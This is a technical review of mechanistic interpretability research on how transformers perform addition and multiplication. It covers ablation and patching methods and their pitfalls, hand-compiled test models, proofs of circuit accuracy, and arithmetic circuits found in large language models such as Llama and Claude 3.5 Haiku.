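*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much they matter once other heads are removed. It tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. The ranking scored 0.94 to 0.97 at finding backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75.

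### Necessary parts that are not enough

Removing a head that fetches a column's digits ruins the answer whatever method the model uses. The head is necessary, but a list of such heads doesn't explain how the model adds. Researchers have to run a proposed circuit alone to find out whether it is sufficient.

Mean-ablating every node outside the 48 in the five-digit addition map left the model with 0.94 of its accuracy, while resample-ablating the same nodes left it with 0.62. Both methods remove the information that varies from question to question, but mean ablation replaces it with a neutral value, and resample ablation replaces it with a specific value that is often wrong.

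Suppose five heads each add +1 to a signal when a carry is due and −1 when it isn't, and the map contains only two of them. On a question with a carry, the two mapped heads contribute +2. Mean ablation replaces the other three heads' outputs with their averages, which are 0 if carries occur half the time, so the total is +2 and the model still carries correctly. Resample ablation may replace them with outputs from a question without a carry. The three heads then contribute −3, so the total is −1 and the digit is wrong.

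Resampling also disturbs the network more than mean ablation does. If a node's output has variance σ² across questions, the average squared distance from the true output is σ² for the mean and 2σ² for a value from an independently drawn question. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 38% of the circuit is missing, and the unmapped heads would never conflict with the mapped ones like this in normal operation. But a score of 0.94 under mean ablation doesn't show that the unmapped heads do nothing, as the five-head example illustrates.

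*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much such choices matter for the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which handles the same task of choosing a name. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole nodes, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. The score also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit could match the model well on average but poorly on many sentences.

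Long carry cascades are so rare in random sums that a circuit could keep 94% of the full model's accuracy and still fail on all of them. Researchers should therefore report a circuit's accuracy separately for each type of carry.

The random control also needs careful interpretation, because almost any random set of nodes would fail. A random set of 48 nodes kept none of the accuracy, but if just ten of the 152 nodes were indispensable, a random 48 would include all ten only about five times in a million. A stricter control would swap a few of the proposed circuit's nodes for others. The borrow experiment did something similar by adding either the ten chosen nodes or ten random ones to the same map.

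### Patching from the wrong question

Satariyan and colleagues tried two ways of changing a carry in their multiplication model. They took questions with carries of 5 and 10 into the same column and patched the position that predicts that column's digit. Patching in the average state of a whole group of questions changed the digit as predicted in about 10% of cases. Patching between pairs of questions with the same or nearly the same column sum did so in 85% to 95%.

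The answer digit depends on both the column sum and the carry. The group average represents one carry but no particular column sum, and it is the same vector for every question. In this comparison, the researchers patched every layer, including the last, after which the state at that position alone determines the digit. The model would then write the same digit every time, while the predicted digit varies from question to question. We should therefore expect a success rate of about 10% by chance, so the failed patch doesn't show whether the model uses the carry.

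For the same reason, the high success rate with matched questions isn't evidence that the model uses the carry. Patching the last layer copies the other question's whole answer digit, and Satariyan and colleagues treat this patch only as a sanity check. Their evidence comes from patches at earlier layers.

They also varied the size of the change. Lowering the carry by some amount should lower the digit by the same amount, modulo 10. When they patched up to the fifth of six layers, the digit in column 3 changed as predicted in 95% to 100% of cases for every amount tested. A change of 10 leaves the digit the same, so that case can't count as support.

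A pair with different column sums could show whether the patched state holds the carry or the running value (the column sum plus the carry):

| | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question being patched | 26 | 10 | 36 | 6 |
| Source of the patch | 23 | 5 | 28 | 8 |

If the state holds the carry, the patched model should compute 26+5=31 and write 1. If it holds the running value, the model should write 8. If the model doesn't use the state, the digit should stay at 6.

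Question pairs that are too similar can also mislead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching can't detect a part whose values are the same in both questions. For example, 45+38 and 45+32 have the same tens digits, so patching a head that fetches only those digits would have no effect, even though the model needs that head for both answers.

### When a carry is readable but won't move

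A probe can succeed on a quantity that the network never computed or doesn't use. Interventions can test for use, but their failures are hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, from November 2026, studied a seven-billion-parameter language model that writes out its working. It compared two versions of the model, one from an early stage of post-training and one from the end. At the end of the question, probes identified the carry into a column with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The study then tried to change the carry in three ways:

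| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Shift the internal values along the probe's direction | No more effect than shifts in random directions |
| Swap a part of the internal values chosen by training | Predicted answer in 1.6% of pairs (early version) and 12.5% (final version) |
| Patch the eight tokens before the column's calculation | Predicted answer in 0 of 64 pairs |

The last two tests used pairs chosen so that a different carry would change exactly one answer digit. The model had to change that digit correctly and keep the others the same.

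The study leaves open whether the model uses carries, because the results can't distinguish between several explanations. The model may spread a carry over several tokens or layers, or encode it in a nonlinear way. The interventions may have been in the wrong place, or the training may have failed to find the right part to swap. The model may also not use a carry in the form tested.

The first intervention is particularly weak evidence because the probes weren't very accurate. One of the places where the study shifted the values was two thirds of the way through the written working, where the probes were only 57% to 61% accurate, so the direction may have had little to do with the carry. The sample was also small. Zero successes in 64 pairs are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%.

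A positive control makes a null result more informative. Before concluding that a carry plays no role, researchers should show that the same intervention has an effect where they know the carry is used, for example in a model with hand-written weights.

### Circuits known in advance

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so researchers can't check a proposed circuit against it. One way around this is to write the weights by hand, so that the circuit is known, and then test whether an interpretability tool finds it. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, has made this possible for several years.

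Even with such a model, the "correct" circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections supplies only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Earlier researchers had tested circuit-finding tools that used resampling, but scored them against an answer key based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key based on the same ablation as the tools, all three tools found the circuit perfectly.

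AI agents can now write such models. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 set every weight in code, without training. It wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, including addition and multiplication. The models from all 26 runs answered all 2,000 hidden test questions correctly. The smallest models with perfect accuracy on the visible questions had a median of 166 parameters. The multiplication model adds shifted partial products, as in long multiplication.

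Mehta and colleagues' models would suit tests of interpretability tools, though they wanted the models to be readable and did not use them for such tests. For their own check, they had an agent describe each model in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt models for the algorithmic tasks were all perfectly accurate, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions were faithful, because the agent could already write accurate models without them. Size is more informative, since the rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, compared with 2,043 times for models rebuilt without a description.

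Hand-written networks are tidier than trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls the networks its language models wrote "programs in network form". A tool that works on such networks may fail on a trained network with overlapping parts and backups. InterpBench reduces this problem with a collection of test models that are compiled and then retrained, so that their weights look more natural but their circuits stay the same. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used InterpBench to build a test with 84 known circuits and 163 labelled components.

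Researchers could also build the known difficulties into a hand-written adder. They could have three heads deliver the same carry to a threshold and see whether a tool finds all three. Or they could store a carry that no later part uses and see whether the tool wrongly includes it in the circuit.

### From experiments to proofs

A proof about a circuit can cover every question, not just the sample tested in an ablation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove minimum levels of accuracy. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to.

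Checking all 17 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of this work and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. The table gives averages over 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
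|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Analyse the model's main paths separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The models are equally accurate in the first and last rows, so the lower guarantee reflects what the explanation misses or only approximates. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using such proofs to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The main obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices and assumed the worst combination of errors, the upper limit they could prove on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

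Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP. They studied modular addition with constant attention, where the phases φ of the neurons at each frequency are spread around a circle. They interpret the MLP as approximating an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Across all inputs, the actual error of the approximation was 3% to 5%. Without checking every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures some of what the MLP does, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Anyone can check the answers to all 3,481 possible questions directly, so the bound is more useful as a test of the explanation.

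The closer analysis also showed that the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the main model's scores, while the clock formula explained 98%, even though attention was constant. Each neuron also has a weaker wave at twice its main frequency. This wave strengthens the signal where the pizza method is weak, when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A model can therefore produce clock-like scores without using the clock method.

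Newer work uses automated solvers to check circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a written program on every input in a stated range, and the solver can return a counterexample if they differ. In one variant, the researchers first replace the circuit's attention with the program, so the result applies to the altered model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably agree with the model over a continuous range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods still work only on small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on pretrained transformers, but it certifies only attention patterns, and only for inputs close to a given one.

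The proofs by Gross and Yip and their colleagues don't cover column addition. A researcher could still test a model on all ten billion five-digit addition questions. Ten-digit addition has 10²⁰ questions, which is too many to test, so a guarantee would have to come from an explanation of the circuit.

### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Find the exact claim. It should state which value a part computes, from which digits, at which position, and which later part uses it. "This head handles carries" is too vague to test.
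2. Work out which results the architecture or the task would produce anyway. Every accurate adder needs each column's digits, for example, so losing accuracy without them supports no particular method.
3. Check the model's accuracy on long cascades, and on columns of 9s that receive no carry.
4. Look for a test that keeps only the proposed circuit. It should report both mean and resample ablation, with results for each type of carry and a control that changes only a few nodes.
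5. Before accepting that a part is unimportant, check whether the researchers also removed it together with its likely backups.
6. In a patching experiment, check that the two questions differ in the quantity of interest and match in everything else that affects the digit. The best prediction is a specific digit that is wrong for both questions. Discount patches at the last layer.
7. Treat a probe result as a lead until an intervention changes the answer as predicted. If the intervention fails, look for a positive control and check the number of cases.
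8. Count the trained models behind the claim, including different random starts and sizes.
9. Think of another method that would give the same results, and look for an experiment that separates the two.

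## Whether large language models use the same parts

Most of the circuits described so far come from models that learned only arithmetic. A large language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, in whatever format the text uses. Researchers have examined arithmetic in several such models, mostly open ones with six to nine billion parameters. They found good counterparts to pair lookup and Fourier features, but weaker evidence for a carry procedure.

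### 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case of pair lookup comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In 2025, the company's researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, made of 30 million units called features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then followed the connections between active features and found two main paths to the answer:

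| Path | Read from the operands | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Sum ends in 5 |
| Size | About 30; about 59 | About 36 plus about 60 | Sum is near 92 |

Later features combine the two results into 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in an addition table. The model needs this step because a feature that reads the two digits directly can't respond to all the pairs with the right sum and only to those pairs, as with the basketball players' names.

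Neither path contains an explicit carry. If the size estimate is off by less than 5, the units digit determines the exact sum. This works for two-digit numbers, but a six-digit sum would need an estimate accurate to within 5 in several hundred thousand, so these two paths alone would not be enough. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it adds.

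To test the paths, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the units path but left most of the size path intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 is the units digit of 9+9, as if the 9 had replaced the 6. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected if the 6 had replaced the 9.

The pair feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some journal citations, where the model predicts the year from the volume number. For volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, it adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. Replacing the pair feature with the one for 9 and 9 gave a cleaner result, changing the year to 1998 as predicted.

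These experiments don't explain how the attention heads find the operands, which is half of pair lookup, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed. The substitute network also reproduces the MLPs with an error of about 22%, and reversing a feature may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. However, the same kinds of features have also been found without a substitute network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the units or tens digit of a sum.

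### Simple rules in separate neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Patching showed that attention heads and MLPs have the same roles in these models as in small ones. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer there.

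In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this computation. Each tends to respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. In 226−68=158, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands or to results with a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the top neurons into such types. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because many weak rules together favour the right answer.

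They then removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the questions that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on other questions. Removing neurons of several relevant types at once lowered accuracy much more, as we would expect if the rules back one another up.

The circuit's main score of 0.96 compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any answer. A right answer that narrowly loses still counts almost in full, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of questions right. The account also predicts errors poorly. Questions that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the questions it got wrong.

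### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started instead with how models encode numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They say the model encodes a number by its position along a line and around four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the line combined with any one circle makes a helix.

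Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so an error of 10° there shifts the answer by about 3. The circle with period 10 can correct this because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on it, which is enough to identify the units digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar split, with one path for the answer's approximate size and another for its units digit.

To test the encoding, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched an operand from one question into another. In GPT-J, patching the full internal state raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching only the fitted helix, which uses nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Patching nine principal components raised it by 73% as much as the full state. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks, including whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

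In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the method proposed for small models that add modulo a prime. But they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. A helix for a+b doesn't show which method the model uses, because small models can produce clock-like results with other methods. The helix for a+b also explains less in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model's gated MLPs are the reason. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two signals, so it could form products of sines and cosines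 more directly than a ReLU neuron could.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

| | Bag of heuristics | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The patterns that single neurons respond to | The encoding of operands and sums |
| Operations | Four | Mainly addition |
| Share explained | 91% of top neurons classified | 86% of the operand's patching effect in GPT-J |
| What is missing | Why some questions fail | How a and b become a+b |

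The percentages measure different things, so the table can't show which account is better. The accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a rule about remainders, and its activity is also a wave with a period of 10.

The rules and the waves can describe the same neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that fall into groups by period. Each group computes the sum for one circle and writes the result in the directions that encode that circle.

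Some disagreement remains. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for sums that begin with 95 or with 9, which a few waves don't describe well. Feucht and colleagues could change an answer by shifting only the waves, but they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, so other information probably contributes too. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, points out that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

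### One adder for numbers and months

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for several tasks. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months around a circle, where it could have counted forward directly.

Feucht and colleagues located the adding step by swapping small parts of the model's internal state between questions. When they replaced only the starting month just before the MLP in layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer almost every time. The same swap just after the MLP had a success rate about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the MLP had merged the two inputs. This is strong evidence for pair lookup, because it identifies the layer that combines the pair.

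They also moved sums between tasks. Putting the internal result of 6+8 into a months question should produce February, and such swaps worked in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Putting the result of a months question into an addition prompt produced the plain sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60% of the time. The model therefore resembles the small transformer that feeds variables into its adder. It can also add correctly but still give the wrong answer: when it failed on questions such as twenty months after October, 63% of the swaps revealed the right sum, which is 30 in this example.

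### Columns and carries

Llama 3 8B reads a number such as 347 as one token, but some evidence suggests that it still works on the digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column. When they replaced the values of the units neurons in 347+231=578 with those from 261+512=773, the answer became 573. Across 200 pairs of questions, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

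These neurons make up about 60% of each MLP layer on average, compared with the 1.5% in the bag of heuristics. The researchers also tested only sums without carries, so their results show some separation between columns but not how one column affects the next.

Addition and subtraction share fewer parts than we might expect from the small mixed models. Of the 100 most column-specific neurons per layer, between 9% and 20% were the same for both operations, far more than the 0.7% expected by chance but still a minority. The small-model study counted whole heads and MLPs, which can be shared even if their neurons are not.

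Kruthoff found the closest match to the small models' attention in three seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, which read each digit as its own token. Each model was given 1,000 four-digit sums. The last column gives the accuracy after removing a chosen pair of attention heads.

| Model | Accuracy | Heads with at least a partial staircase | Accuracy without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 33% | 164 | 17% |
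| Llemma | 87% | 190 | 30% |
| Zephyr | 85% | 239 | 34% or 35%, depending on the pair |

The models could still respond in the usual way without these heads. But Kruthoff tried pairs of heads from a short list until one lowered accuracy, so the size of the drop partly reflects that selection. The drop also doesn't show how the models add.

The internal values give a better hint of carrying. Partway through Llemma, they cluster by whether a column's digits add up to 10 or more. In later layers, they cluster by whether the column receives a carry, as in the two-layer models. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, and it does not include a test of the effect of changing a carry.

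Errors suggest the same conclusion but can't prove it. Kruthoff found that 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's were carrying mistakes. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also treats a digit that is one too high or too low as a sign of a wrong internal carry. That inference assumes the model added the column's own digits correctly. An inaccurate size estimate could produce the same error without any carry signal.

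### When the answer appears

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Information | When a probe can read it |
|---|---|
| Form of the question, such as a+b or a+a | Almost perfectly by layer 14 |
| Carries | From layer 14, almost perfectly by layer 19 |
| Sum within a narrow range | Sharp rise at layer 16, almost perfectly from layer 19 |
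| Separate digits of the sum | Reliably after about layer 28 |

Yan interprets this as a sequence in which the model recognises the question, computes the result, represents its digits and then writes the answer. The order is less clear than this suggests. Carries and sums become readable at about the same depth, so the probes don't show that one leads to the other. The "sum" probe also only had to distinguish neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. That digit must therefore be readable by layer 19, well before the stage at which Yan places the separate digits.

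The carry result may not reflect any carrying by the model. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that one of the operands reaches the last position at about layer 15. Carries may become readable there only because a probe can then compute them from both operands.

There is stronger evidence about when the sum is computed. Separate studies of Llama 3 models place it between layers 16 and 19, and Feucht and colleagues confirmed this with swaps that changed the answer.

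### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rule-like neurons stay the same when the question changes form. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of neurons important in all three forms. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only a few hundred shared neurons per layer in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the right answer's relative score for addition and subtraction.

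They then took calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. However, the copied neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying them may just transfer the answer from the successful run. The result shows that the answer is encoded compatibly in both forms, but it doesn't show where the failed run went wrong.

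The neurons' roles also vary more across the three forms than the set of neurons does. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, compared with 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, because one neuron can follow several rules.

Work on newer models supports the broader claim. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied three Qwen3 models from 2025, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but a different circuit when asked only to spell out the expression. The circuit therefore depended more on the operation than on the symbols. But this method compares the connections that matter for each task, and similar connections could still carry out different methods of adding.

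### What differs in a model trained on text

How a large model splits numbers into tokens determines which small-model findings can apply to it. If 347 is one token, the model can't have a digit staircase, and if it produces the answer as one token, it has no later steps in which to resolve the lower carries. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that give each digit its own token.

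The parts are harder to separate in deeper models. A two-layer model can combine its first layer's results only in its second layer. In Llama-3-8B, half of the 32 layers can contribute to the answer after the operands arrive, and many neurons can each contribute a little, so backup components are likely to be common.

The training data differs too. Researchers can fill a small model's training set with long carries, whereas ordinary text contains few. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this is why their small multiplication model has an explicit carry while studies of large models often find only heuristics. One could test this by training two otherwise identical language models and adding sums with long carries to the data of only one.

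Large models can also write out their working, which stores intermediate results as tokens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested this with 100 addition problems. An early version of its seven-billion-parameter model answered 19% correctly when given the first two thirds of its own working, and 89% when given all of it. This shows that the text affects the answer, but the full working usually ends with the answer, so the model may only have copied it. Changing one written carry and removing everything after it would better test whether the model uses that carry in the next column.
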